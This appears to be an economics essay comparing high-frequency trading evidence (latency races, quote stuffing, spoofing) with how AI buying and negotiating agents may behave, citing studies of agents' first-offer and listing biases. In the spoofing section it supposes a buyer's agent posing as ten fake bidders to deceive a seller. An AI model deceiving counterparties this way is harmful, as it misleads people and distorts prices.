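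The newcomer could react in under two milliseconds and made about 1,400 trades per stock per day. It behaved mostly like an ordinary market maker. In four out of five of its trades, someone else accepted an offer it had posted (confirmed in Menkveld's published version, 2013). After fees, it earned €1.55 per trade from the spread but lost €0.68 because prices moved against it, which left about €0.88. A trader that profited from other people's out-of-date offers would instead pay the spread and gain from price changes.

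The benefit to investors is harder to measure. Jovanovic and Menkveld (2010), in *Middlemen in Limit-Order Markets*, compared the first 77 trading days of 2007 with the same period in 2008 and estimated a 29% improvement, after allowing for reduced depth. Spreads on Dutch shares stayed level over that year, while markets became more volatile and Belgian spreads rose by 35%. The value of trading in Dutch shares also fell by 13% relative to Belgian ones. Either some investors stayed away, or the fast trader replaced older middlemen who used to trade among themselves. Jovanovic and Menkveld also warned that Chi-X might have chosen Dutch shares because their spreads were temporarily wide.

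The new exchange helped narrow spreads, because it paid traders a rebate when others accepted their offers and didn't charge for cancelled orders. But spreads hardly improved until the fast trader arrived. They stayed narrow on December 24 and 31, when the fast trader was almost absent, which Menkveld took as a sign that other firms had followed it.

Computers made it easier for new exchanges to compete. Human traders tended to go where everyone else was, since checking prices elsewhere meant a phone call and perhaps a missed trade. A computer can check two exchanges almost as easily as one. Shopping agents could help new online marketplaces in the same way, if the established marketplaces give the agents access.

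Menkveld and Zoican (2014) argue in *Need for Speed?* that a faster exchange can widen spreads, because market makers' offers are then more likely to meet fast speculators than ordinary investors. Ordinary investors also get worse prices because they are slow. In *High Frequency Quoting*, Hasbrouck (2012) estimated from US data for 2011 that traders who took longer than 0.8 seconds to reach the market got prices 1.8 basis points worse than faster traders. On a $10,000 order that is $1.80, about ten times what autoquote saved. But this estimate compares slow and fast traders in 2011, so it doesn't show that slow traders did worse than in earlier years. The rapid price flickering that causes the gap showed no strong upward trend between 2001 and 2011.

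### When prices move sharply

Narrow spreads on quiet days are worth less if market makers leave when investors most need them. Traditional market makers had a duty to trade against sudden price movements, but they largely disappeared as exchanges automated. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) found that high-frequency traders filled this gap when a single stock moved sharply, even though they had no such duty. On average, they bought when slower traders rushed to sell and sold when slower traders rushed to buy. But when several stocks moved sharply at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that they caused the extreme movements.

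A market maker can probably absorb a loss in one stock more easily than losses in fifty at once. This makes liquidity least reliable in a general panic, as on May 6, 2010. Someone who sells $10,000 of shares at a price 1% too low loses $100, which would cancel the 17-cent saving on each of nearly 600 orders.

### Cheaper comparison outside finance

When someone buys a used bicycle, the nearest equivalents to a published bid-ask spread are the effort of haggling and the variation in what people pay for the same thing. If AI agents had the same effect on shopping as algorithms had on share trading, both should fall.

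Life insurance offers some evidence on price differences. Around 1996, websites began letting Americans compare prices for term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a fixed period. Customers answered some medical questions and got dozens of quotes within seconds, which only brokers had been able to do before. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, Brown and Goolsbee (2000) estimated that the growth of the internet reduced term life prices by 8–15%. They put the gain to customers at $115 million to $215 million a year, and perhaps more.

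Brown and Goolsbee didn't know which customers had used the sites, so they used a survey of almost 100,000 people to work out how quickly internet use had spread among people of different ages, states, occupations and incomes. They also looked at almost 11,000 policies sold between 1992 and 1997. Once the sites opened, prices fell faster for groups that had gone online faster. Before that, greater internet use had made no difference. It also had no effect on the price of *whole life* policies, which include a savings plan and which the sites didn't cover. If richer or healthier groups had been getting cheaper insurance for other reasons, their whole life policies should probably have become cheaper too.

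The insurance savings were much larger than those from autoquote. At the average 1993 price, $250,000 of cover cost $800 a year, so a reduction of 8–15% would have saved $64–$120. Share trading was already cheap by 2003, while insurance customers had hardly been able to compare prices. Most shopping is closer to insurance in this respect, so agents could save shoppers more there than in share trading.

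Brown and Goolsbee found that price differences grew when the sites first appeared and shrank only as more people used them. They explain this with a model by the economist Dale Stahl, in which some customers see every price and the rest must pay to visit each shop. Shops all charge the same high price if nobody can compare, and the same low price if everyone can. When only some can, a shop can either cut its price to win the customers who compare or keep it high for those who don't, so prices spread out. In one simulation, the spread kept growing until about a tenth of customers could see every price. The average price falls throughout as more customers compare, so people who never compare also benefit.

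Because agents still place only a tiny share of orders, they could widen price differences before narrowing them. But many people already compare prices online, so comparison shopping is further along for most goods than it was for insurance in 1996.

The insurance result may not carry over to goods whose prices depend on haggling. Term life policies are fairly standard, and the sites showed quotes that any customer of the same age and health could get. A seller's agent could instead negotiate a different price with each buyer. Even for goods with posted prices, early studies gave mixed results. Brown and Goolsbee mention studies that found online prices for books and CDs varied widely, and others that found some goods, including cars, cost more online than in shops. But an agent that can read contracts might be able to compare whole life policies, which the websites of the 1990s couldn't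 do.

Automated procurement is closer to AI bargaining than automated trading is, since companies such as Walmart and Maersk already let software negotiate with their suppliers. But a lower price for the buyer may just mean a smaller gain for the supplier. A fair test would count both sides' costs and include failed negotiations, much as Hendershott and colleagues separated what investors saved from what market makers kept.

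### Who would be the market maker for a bicycle?

Trading algorithms had a central order book, which may have mattered more than their intelligence. In a 1993 experiment, the economists Gode and Sunder had computer programs bid at random in a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both post prices. The programs' only rule was never to trade at a loss, yet they captured almost as much of the possible surplus as human traders did. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes from such results that a market's efficiency comes mostly from its rules. By default, AI agents deal one-to-one, without an order book.

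Aldridge therefore compares them with dealer markets, where customers negotiate privately with professionals. Many bonds trade this way, and small customers have often done badly. Green and colleagues found in 2007 that dealers in US municipal bonds charged the highest markups on the smallest trades. Easier search should help, since dealers offer better prices when customers can find alternatives. Publishing prices after each sale also helped. When a US system called TRACE began doing this for corporate bonds, trading costs fell for the bonds it covered. People buying goods through private messages would lack that information unless a marketplace or regulator collected it.

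Agents could also ask many sellers for a quote at once. Bond and derivatives traders already do this electronically, and it can work even for bonds that rarely trade. Yet in one derivatives market, customers typically ask only a few dealers. A dealer who wins a request sent to many others may worry that they misjudged the price, and the request reveals what the customer wants. A plumber who knows that forty others are bidding might likewise raise the quote to allow for hidden problems, or not reply.

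None of this provides a market maker, someone willing to buy the bicycle now and look for the next owner later. Used-goods dealers play this role, but at a much higher cost than a trader on an exchange. The trader Menkveld studied ended about 70% of days holding no shares in a given stock. It made money from price changes only on positions it held for less than five seconds, and lost the most on those it held for between a minute and an hour. A dealer might hold a bicycle for weeks, and also has to inspect, store and perhaps repair it. The seller may know about a fault that the dealer misses. AI could help estimate a resale price, but the gap between what a dealer pays and charges will probably stay wide.

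Without a dealer, the owner has to wait until someone wants that particular bicycle. An agent makes waiting easier because it can keep searching in the background, but it can't help an owner who needs the money by Friday. Buyers and sellers also lose a standing price to compare offers with.

Dealers don't always improve matters. Jovanovic and Menkveld add dealers to Myerson and Satterthwaite's $0–$100 example, in which a posted price produces an average gain of $12.50. If the dealers learn of changes in an item's resale value before anyone else, ordinary people stop posting offers for fear of being exploited, and every sale goes through a dealer. The dealer finds a buyer for only half of what it buys and has no use for the rest, so the average gain falls to $6.25. But if the buyer or seller already knows more than the other, a well-informed dealer can help by enabling sales that distrust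 would have prevented. Used goods often fit this second case because the owner knows the item's faults.

Software can run a market where no dealer is willing to, if someone pays for it. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The software always quotes a price, which rises as people buy, and its formula caps the sponsor's loss. For an event with two possible outcomes, a sponsor could keep trading open while risking at most about $69, or risk more so that each purchase moves the price less. But unlike used goods, the contracts for each outcome are identical, and the software doesn't have to store or inspect them. A sponsor who offered to buy any used bicycle at a price set by formula would mostly attract owners whose bicycles were worth less than the formula assumed.

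## Do races for speed waste the gains?

Trading algorithms saved investors money partly because they could withdraw out-of-date offers quickly. But other traders can use the same speed to accept those offers before they are withdrawn, which is known as *latency arbitrage*. It has led trading firms to spend heavily to be a few millionths of a second faster than each other. That spending is wasted if it only decides which firm gets a profit that someone would have made anyway.

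### Ten firms and one old price

News that affects the whole US stock market often moves prices first in Chicago, where traders trade futures on the S&P 500 share index. Suppose a market maker in New York is offering to buy a share at $19.99 and sell it at $20.01. The Chicago price jumps, and the share is now worth $20.10.

1. Ten fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at practically the same moment.
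2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $20.01.
3. The other nine firms send orders to buy at $20.01.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. Otherwise, the first buyer pays $20.01 for a share worth $20.10, and the rest learn that they were too late.

All ten firms had the same information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that public news is enough to create a profit like this, even if all the firms are equally fast, because an exchange that handles messages one by one has to process one firm's message first.

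The market maker recovers its losses by charging ordinary investors the spread. Suppose every offer is for 100 shares, investors accept 90 offers an hour, and news moves the price by 10 cents ten times an hour. With a half-spread of one cent, investors pay the market maker $90 an hour. Each race is worth nine cents a share, or $9. The market maker loses nine of the ten races, which costs it $81 and leaves it with $9. Each of its nine rivals wins one race an hour and also makes $9.

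No firm would gain by switching roles, so this is an equilibrium. In general, the spread settles where

investor trades per hour × half-spread = price jumps per hour × (size of jump − half-spread)

At this spread, market making and racing pay equally, because 90 × 1 cent = 10 × 9 cents. If the spread were wider, market making would pay better, and rivals would undercut the market maker. If it were narrower, the market maker would earn more by joining the race than by posting offers.

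In the model, new firms join the race as long as they can win more than it costs to compete. If equipment, data and staff cost each firm $9 an hour, ten firms break even, and the whole $90 an hour that investors pay is spent on speed. If the cost doubles, only five firms can afford to race, but together they still spend $90 an hour. If every firm becomes twice as fast, each wins as often as before and investors pay the same spread.

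Because the model leaves out the other costs of market making, including losses to people who really know more, its spread would fall to zero without races. In a real market, ending races would remove only part of the spread.

### Faster races for the same prize

Budish and colleagues tested whether competition shrinks the profits that traders race for. They compared the S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago with a fund in New York that holds the same shares. The two prices should always move together, so whenever one moved first, a trader could buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed about the same. These firms competed by getting faster, whereas rivals in most industries would have competed the profit away by offering customers better prices.

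This single pair of investments was worth about $75 million a year. By the end, New York prices caught up with Chicago 90 milliseconds sooner, but it is hard to think of anyone outside the race whose decisions would improve as a result. Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and execute them together, so that a tiny speed advantage would no longer win anything.

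### Counting races in London

Estimates for one pair of investments can't show how much latency arbitrage costs a whole market. Ordinary exchange data doesn't help much either, because it omits failed orders, and without them a race looks like any other trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records that include failed orders, which the UK's financial regulator had requested from the London Stock Exchange. The records cover all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

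In the study, a race meant that at least two participants went for the same offer at almost exactly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange put it ahead.

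About 22% of the trading in these companies' shares took place in races. Six firms had 82% of the wins and, because they entered so many races, 87% of the losses. They took about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42% of them. On balance, they profited at the expense of everyone else who posted offers.

The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money within a second. Aquilina and colleagues compare the profits to a tax of 0.53 basis points on all trading outside the races, or 53 cents on a $10,000 order. They accept that ordinary households needn't worry about this, but a fund that trades $10 billion of shares a year would lose about $530,000. Investors in the sample paid just over 3 basis points to trade, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper.

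The total came to about £60 million a year in the UK. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, it was about $5 billion, or from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together the messages must be to count as a race. The global figure is much less certain than the London counts, because it assumes that nine weeks on one exchange are typical. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

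Some of that $5 billion may be profit rather than waste. In the model, new firms keep joining until spending on speed has used up the whole prize. But if six firms can win most races year after year, newcomers probably find it hard to join, and the six may keep part of the prize. That part would still cost investors money, but it would be a transfer to the trading firms rather than a loss to society.

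The races have not cancelled out the benefits of automation. Aquilina and colleagues describe the move to electronic trading as a clear improvement overall, with most of the savings coming before the mid-2000s.

### What happened when it rained

The weather provided a separate test. Microwave towers between Chicago and New York carry signals about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable. In 2011 and 2012, only a few firms had access to the towers, and when heavy rain or snow disrupted the signals, those firms had to use the cable like everyone else. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that New York prices then reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later, exactly the difference in travel time between microwave and cable. Trading costs fell by up to 5.2%, and market makers' losses to traders with newer information fell by up to 6.7%.

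In a 2016 draft, Shkilko and Sokolov compared readings taken every 15 minutes from 83 weather stations along the route with trading in 100 popular funds. Rain might also have affected the mood of traders in the two cities, so they repeated the test using only rain in Ohio, where all the networks pass but few financial firms have offices, and the result held. Trading costs in Chicago didn't change, which makes sense because the news was travelling from there to New York.

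In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company started selling the latest prices from each city to anyone who subscribed, and others soon copied it. After that, rain no longer affected trading costs in New York. Costs also fell and people traded more, although a comparison of a few months before and after could reflect other market changes.

Rain had a smaller effect than the 17% that Aquilina and colleagues calculated for ending races. This is not surprising, since rain only took away one group's head start and firms could still race each other over the cable. Giving everyone the same speed seems to reduce the harm without removing it.

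### When the first offer wins

AI agents will race only if being first gets them something. In a private negotiation it usually doesn't, but a buyer's agent can reward speed by accident if it takes the first acceptable offer it receives.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly from Microsoft, found that AI agents favoured the first proposal they received. They built a simulated market in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked about prices and services, and received proposals. They were told to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements, but every model chose the first proposal in 60–100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some of the tests. The third proposal often had almost no chance.

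A business's position in the search results had little effect on leading models' choices, so they could compare options presented together, but they had trouble with offers that came one after another. A restaurant whose customers used these models would gain more from replying a second sooner than from lowering its prices, and Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race in response speed. As on an exchange, if every restaurant replied twice as fast, none would gain customers.

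Hasty choices might also explain why more options made customers worse off. When agents saw a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early proposal, though they didn't test this directly. The customers and businesses were invented, and the agents couldn't learn from one purchase to the next.

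Models have improved since then, but it isn't clear that this habit has gone. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in New York. Five weaker models nearly always took the first hotel listed, while the other 23 chose by price and quality. But the hotels were listed side by side, a format leading models could already handle in 2025. Another test of AI shoppers, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), still found a strong preference for options presented early.

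A buyer can end this race alone, unlike an investor on an exchange. Someone who needs a plumber next week can tell their agent to collect quotes until this evening and then compare them, so a plumber gains nothing by replying in a millisecond. Sellers might respond with offers that expire after ten seconds. But they have little reason to make such offers to an agent that never accepts them, as long as the buyer has other sellers to choose from.

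Being first can also help within a negotiation. In a simulated camera sale in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers paid the most when the seller opened at $550, less when the seller opened at $520, and the least when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market influenced even agents on the other side, who were free to ignore it. In Rubinstein's model, the advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks, but an agent swayed by the first number it sees would still give that advantage to an opponent who goes first.

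### Paying for a cleverer agent

Where speed doesn't matter, people can still try to outspend each other on stronger models and longer reasoning. Suppose $20 of the bicycle's $100 surplus goes to the two sides in proportion to what they spend on computing power. In economist Gordon Tullock's well-known model of such contests, each side would spend $5. They would then split the $20 evenly, just as they would have if neither had spent anything, so the $10 they spent in total would be wasted.

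In the same model, ten rivals instead of two would together spend $18 of the $20 prize, so a negotiation between two parties may waste a smaller share of the prize than a race among many. A firm that is a millionth of a second faster on an exchange also takes the whole prize, while a slightly better negotiator presumably gets only a slightly better price.

Suppose the buyer instead spends $5 on a wider search, and the agent finds another bicycle at the same price that is worth $30 more to the buyer. This spending creates value. One way to tell the two kinds of spending apart is to ask what would happen if both sides spent more. If they would end up with the same deal and less money, the spending only moves surplus from one side to the other, but if they would have more to share, at least some of the spending is productive.

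A better model can increase the total gains from a deal and change how the two sides split them. In the supply negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, the weakest models captured 91.0% of the possible surplus and the strongest captured 98.9%, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest never did. Swapping which side had the stronger model moved about 17 percentage points of the surplus from one side to the other. A company deciding whether to upgrade would count both effects, but only the larger surplus makes the two companies better off together.

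These figures also suggest that upgrades benefit society less as models improve. Once the two sides together captured 98.9% of the possible gains, a better model could add at most $1.10 to a $100 deal, apart from any savings in time. Any further gain for its principal would have to come from the other side.

Longer reasoning looks more productive in this experiment. When GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer, the agents agreed sooner, and the split between buyer and seller didn't change. But longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with other kinds of work. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 produced 6.6 times as much reasoning at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, without doing consistently better at its tasks. About two thirds of the reasoning at the highest setting still counted as useful, so simply cutting it short may not be the best way to reduce waste. A lower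 effort setting would probably still be cheaper, since the user would pay for much less reasoning.

People may not need to spend much to compete over the split. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the biggest influence on it by far was how patient each agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation. Changing an instruction costs nothing. If people competed by giving their agents increasingly stubborn instructions, they would use little computing power, but they could still waste surplus through delays and failed deals.

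A more expensive model also won't necessarily find what its user wants. In Kireyev's hotel test, more capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't all favor the same kind of room. Given the same choices, the average price of the rooms booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. If an agent looks for a better hotel when its user wanted a cheaper one, the extra money spent on searching is wasted.

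### Goods that invite a race

People race for things that are scarce, sell for less than many buyers would pay, and go to whoever orders first. If a concert ticket costs $80 and fans would pay $200, whoever gets it gains $120, far more than the £2 at stake in a typical race in London. For a thousand tickets, the total gain is $120,000, and resellers could together spend nearly that much on faster agents and still profit. Restaurant tables, campsites, limited-edition trainers and scarce graphics cards can set off the same kind of race.

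If everyone had an equally fast agent, a first-come, first-served ticket sale would become a lottery. That might be better for fans who now spend their mornings refreshing a web page. The waste starts when some fans pay for a faster agent and the others have to do the same to keep up.

Races also discourage people from approving purchases themselves. Checking the total and confirming with a fingerprint takes several seconds, and by then another agent may have bought the last ticket. People who want scarce goods will be tempted to let their agents buy without approval, up to a spending cap like the ones Walmart offers. Agents would then be least supervised in sales where there is no time to correct a mistake.

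Something very close to latency arbitrage could occur in the copper trade. If the price of copper rises on a metals exchange, agents could rush to order from any supplier whose website still shows the old price. A supplier that often lost money this way would have to charge all its customers more, much as a market maker widens its spread. But a supplier could reserve the right to confirm each order before it becomes binding, which a market maker on a typical exchange can't do. Someone selling a used bicycle has the same protection. If fifty agents reply within a second to a listing at $200, the seller can tell that the price was too low and ask for more.

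Speed brings little advantage in most purchases. A television that every shop has in stock will still be there in an hour, and an insurer can sell the same policy to any number of people. A firm that asks suppliers for bids by Friday has no reason to prefer a bid that arrives on Monday. In these markets, principals would do better to spend their money on a wider search than on a faster agent.

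## Can agents flood a market with offers?

When agents search more widely, they send more messages, and too many can clog a market. Exchanges have had this problem with *quote stuffing*, in which a trader places many orders and cancels them almost immediately.

Suppose a trading firm sends 5,000 orders in a second and cancels them all. Its rivals' computers have to process every order in case it matters, but the firm can ignore its own orders because it knows they don't matter. Races between trading firms are so close that delaying rivals by a thousandth of a second could decide who wins. A burst of orders can also make one exchange's prices lag behind another's, which lets the firm trade on the difference. The burst can also hide how much anyone really wants to buy or sell.

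### Hundreds of bursts a day

In *Quote Stuffing*, Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016) searched 2010 US market data for extreme spikes in the number of quote updates. They found spikes on every trading day, and more than 74% of US-listed securities had at least one. During these spikes, the affected securities were less liquid, cost more to trade and had more volatile prices.

Gao and Mizrach (2017), in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, looked at cancellations instead. They went through Nasdaq's order messages from 2008 to 2016 minute by minute and counted an episode when a stock or fund met three conditions:

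- Very fast cancellations were at least 30 standard deviations (a measure of how much a number usually varies) above their average for the same minute over the previous 22 trading days.
- There were at least 500 of them in that minute.
- Reuters published no news about the stock on that day, the day before or the day after.

The number of episodes peaked in 2011 at an average of 917 a day, spread over 273 of the roughly 7,000 stocks and funds that Gao and Mizrach examined. They examined each one for 380 minutes a day, so at most one minute in 2,900 counted as an episode. From 2013 onwards there were about 200 episodes a day.

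In the minute after an episode began, the median spread on Nasdaq was 23.4 basis points, compared with 20.0 in the same minute a day earlier. That adds about $1.70 to the cost of a $10,000 order. Prices also moved more. In the most volatile tenth of cases, they varied by at least 1.11% within the minute, up from 0.43%.

Bursts may also delay the public price feed. In 2015 and 2016, Gao and Mizrach estimated that 268 fast cancellations in one stock slowed its feed by a millisecond, but the link between cancellations and delays was statistically reliable in only 11–15% of episodes. The fastest firms get prices directly from the exchanges, so delays mostly hurt everyone else.

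These counts depend heavily on the definition. Griffith (2017), in *Order Execution Quality in Equity Options Markets*, set a threshold of only four standard deviations above the day's average but required orders and cancellations to spike together. Using this definition, Griffith found 2,585 episodes in 21 days on three options exchanges.

None of these studies proves that anyone meant to clog the market. A rumour or a large order can both set off a burst and widen spreads. Apple's shares had many bursts between 2008 and 2012, but all happened around the time of a Reuters report, so Gao and Mizrach left them out. Traders also react to news that Reuters doesn't carry. The busiest minute in the data, with more than 8.2 million messages, came on April 23, 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House. Two trading programs can also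 cause a burst by accident if each keeps responding to the other's latest order.

Another test for quote stuffing uses the way Nasdaq sends out its data. *Know Thy Model* (2014) explains that Nasdaq divides stocks alphabetically between six channels, so a flood of messages about one stock could delay messages about others in the same channel. The economists Gai, Yao and Ye found that message traffic for stocks on the same Nasdaq server tended to rise and fall together. This fits quote stuffing, but related investments can have similar ticker symbols, so ordinary news could also produce some of the pattern.

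### Why honest traders cancel most of their orders

In 2013, traders in US stocks cancelled 96.8% of their orders before anyone accepted them, and 90% within a second. *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) found that honest market making can explain most of this, because market makers have to keep their offers up to date.

Suppose a share's value changes 30 times in an hour and five trades take place. After each of these 35 events, the market maker revises its offer to buy and its offer to sell, which takes 70 messages. If it posts the same offers on ten exchanges, it sends 700 messages, or 140 for every trade. In Khomyn and Putniņš's model, this *order-to-trade ratio* is

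2 × number of exchanges × (changes in value + trades) ÷ trades

The average US stock traded on about two exchanges in 1998 and ten in 2018. In the model, this increase alone makes the ratio five times higher. The ratio also rose after the New York Stock Exchange introduced autoquote, which also made trading cheaper for investors.

Khomyn and Putniņš compared the model's predictions with actual ratios for a sample of stocks in November 2018. In 17% of the 715 daily readings, the ratio was higher than the model predicted for honest market making. A regulator might investigate those cases first. But the model assumes that market makers follow only one source of news, the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Many follow more than one, so honest market making may also explain some of the 17%.

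Competition can also make offers flicker. Two sellers may undercut each other by a cent at a time until the price is barely worth selling at, and then one returns to the original price and the cycle starts again. Hasbrouck compared this explanation with another, that a single trader causes the flickering. A single trader would have the most control over the best price when few others were competing to set it, but he found that prices flickered more when exchanges competed more. He concluded that undercutting was the more likely cause, though he didn't rule out some quote stuffing.

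### Orders meant to mislead

*Spoofing* means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. For example, a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares might place several large buy orders just below the current price to make demand look strong. When others raise their bids, the trader sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Unlike quote stuffing, spoofing works only if other traders believe the orders are real.

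In 2010, the US brokerage industry's regulator fined the firm Trillium and nine of its traders $2.26 million for a form of spoofing that uses several fake orders at once. In 2018, the regulator of US futures markets brought five times as many spoofing cases as its yearly average over the previous eight years. High cancellation rates have helped regulators find suspects and served as evidence in court.

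Spoofing could be easier in private bargaining than on an exchange, where someone may accept a fake order before the spoofer cancels it. Suppose the bicycle's buyer, who would pay up to $400, has an agent write to the owner as ten different people, each offering about $300. The owner concludes that this is the going rate and accepts the buyer's real offer of $310. If the owner had accepted one of the fake offers, that "buyer" would have stopped replying. An agent can play ten buyers almost for free, and there is no exchange record for a regulator to examine.

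### When asking costs nothing

Agents could also flood a market without misleading anyone. Suppose a town has 100 plumbers and 1,000 customers who each need one job done. If each customer asks three plumbers for a quote, the average plumber gets 30 requests and wins 10 jobs. If every customer's agent asks all 100, each plumber gets 1,000 requests but still wins 10 jobs on average.

Each customer gains something by asking one more plumber, but together they give plumbers far more quoting to do. The plumbers' own agents could price simple jobs, but for a job that requires a visit, a plumber would have to ignore most requests, including some from customers who would have been a good match.

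Job applications already show some of these effects. LinkedIn's chief executive says people are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*), though AI is probably only part of the reason. Hiring has slowed even though applying has become quicker (Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). In a survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, two thirds of UK employers said AI-generated applications were slowing their hiring. In New Zealand, 44% of workers told the software company Employment Hero that an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search, and the company partly blames floods of AI-generated applications (Edmunds (2026), in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*). Both companies sell hiring services, so they benefit if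 employers see this as a problem.

When AI makes applications easy to write, each one also becomes less informative. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, so it was some evidence of the applicant's ability and how much they wanted the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term work. Employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Before language models arrived, employers would pay noticeably more for someone whose application was tailored to the job, but afterwards they wouldn't.

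Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could not judge ability from written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers would therefore end up with worse matches even if they spent no more time reading applications.

The actual effect may be smaller, because employers can look at other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined what happened when a hiring platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters became more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%, and it fell furthest among experienced employers. Employers paid more attention to work histories, which AI can't improve as easily. This presumably makes it harder to get a first job.

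*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved job applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get the applicants more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

Making messages easier to send can be useful. Suppose a health insurer wrongly rejects 100 claims, but only five patients appeal because an appeal takes an afternoon. If an agent could write one in a minute, the other 95 might also get their money. But patients whose claims the insurer rightly rejected could appeal just as easily. If the insurer used AI to turn down appeals, patients' agents could send more, and the cases that needed a human reviewer might wait longer. Still, appeals would remain more informative than cover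 letters because the reviewer could check them against medical records and the policy.

### Writing for an agent instead of a person

Sellers can also compete for an agent's attention by changing how they present a product. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what sways AI buyers. In each trial, an agent chose one of eight versions of a product, such as toothpaste or a washing machine. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

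The table shows how a change would affect a product that an agent otherwise chooses 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents also preferred products with more reviews. Depending on the model, a seller who doubled a product's reviews could charge 17–37% more without losing sales. This gives sellers a reason to post large numbers of fake reviews, which AI makes cheap to write.

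Position also mattered, but its effect varied by model. GPT-4.1 tended to choose from the left-hand column of the page, Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. After Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so a seller who had adapted to the old version would have had to adapt again.

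Allouah and colleagues then gave another AI system the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. They ran 200 trials with the old description and 200 with the new one. The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the time there was no statistically significant change, but one phone case gained 23.6 points.

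The price and the product had not changed, so these gains came entirely from rival sellers. Some of the new descriptions may have helped the agent find a better match. But if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, much of the advantage could disappear while they all kept paying for rewrites. Kireyev's hotel test suggests that newer models may be harder to sway.

### Can better filters stop the flood?

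Even if a buyer's agent can easily read thousands of messages, a flood can do harm, because senders may spend everything they stand to gain on sending them. Suppose a building job would earn a contractor $50, each message costs a cent to send, and every message has the same chance of winning the job. Contractors gain by sending more until there are 5,000 messages, which together cost them $50. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, they can send 50,000 and still spend the whole $50, as in the races for speed.

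The buyer also pays, because its agent has to read the messages. At a tenth of a cent per message, the cost of reading rises from $5 to $50. Throwing away nine tenths of the messages at random would reduce that cost, but it wouldn't discourage anyone from sending them, because the lower chance of getting through would be offset by less competition among those that did. Choosing the best-written messages would be no better, because contractors would pay for better writing.

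A filter reduces the flood when it leaves unsuitable senders no chance of success. If the agent considers only licensed contractors who are free next week and will commit to a price, others gain nothing by sending offers. But this works only for facts the agent can verify. It could check a licence in a public register, but would have more trouble verifying a claim to do careful work.

Filters also make mistakes, and these matter more as unsuitable offers increase. Suppose an agent receives 20 suitable offers and 10,000 unsuitable ones. If its filter rejects 5% of the suitable offers and 99% of the unsuitable ones, 19 suitable offers and 100 unsuitable ones remain. If ten times as many unsuitable offers arrive, 1,000 get through. A stricter filter would probably reject more of the suitable offers too.

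Recruiters already turn away real candidates they mistake for AI. In a survey reported in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026), 90% admitted doing this. The figure doesn't measure how often it happens, but each time, an applicant loses a chance at a job and the employer may lose a good worker.

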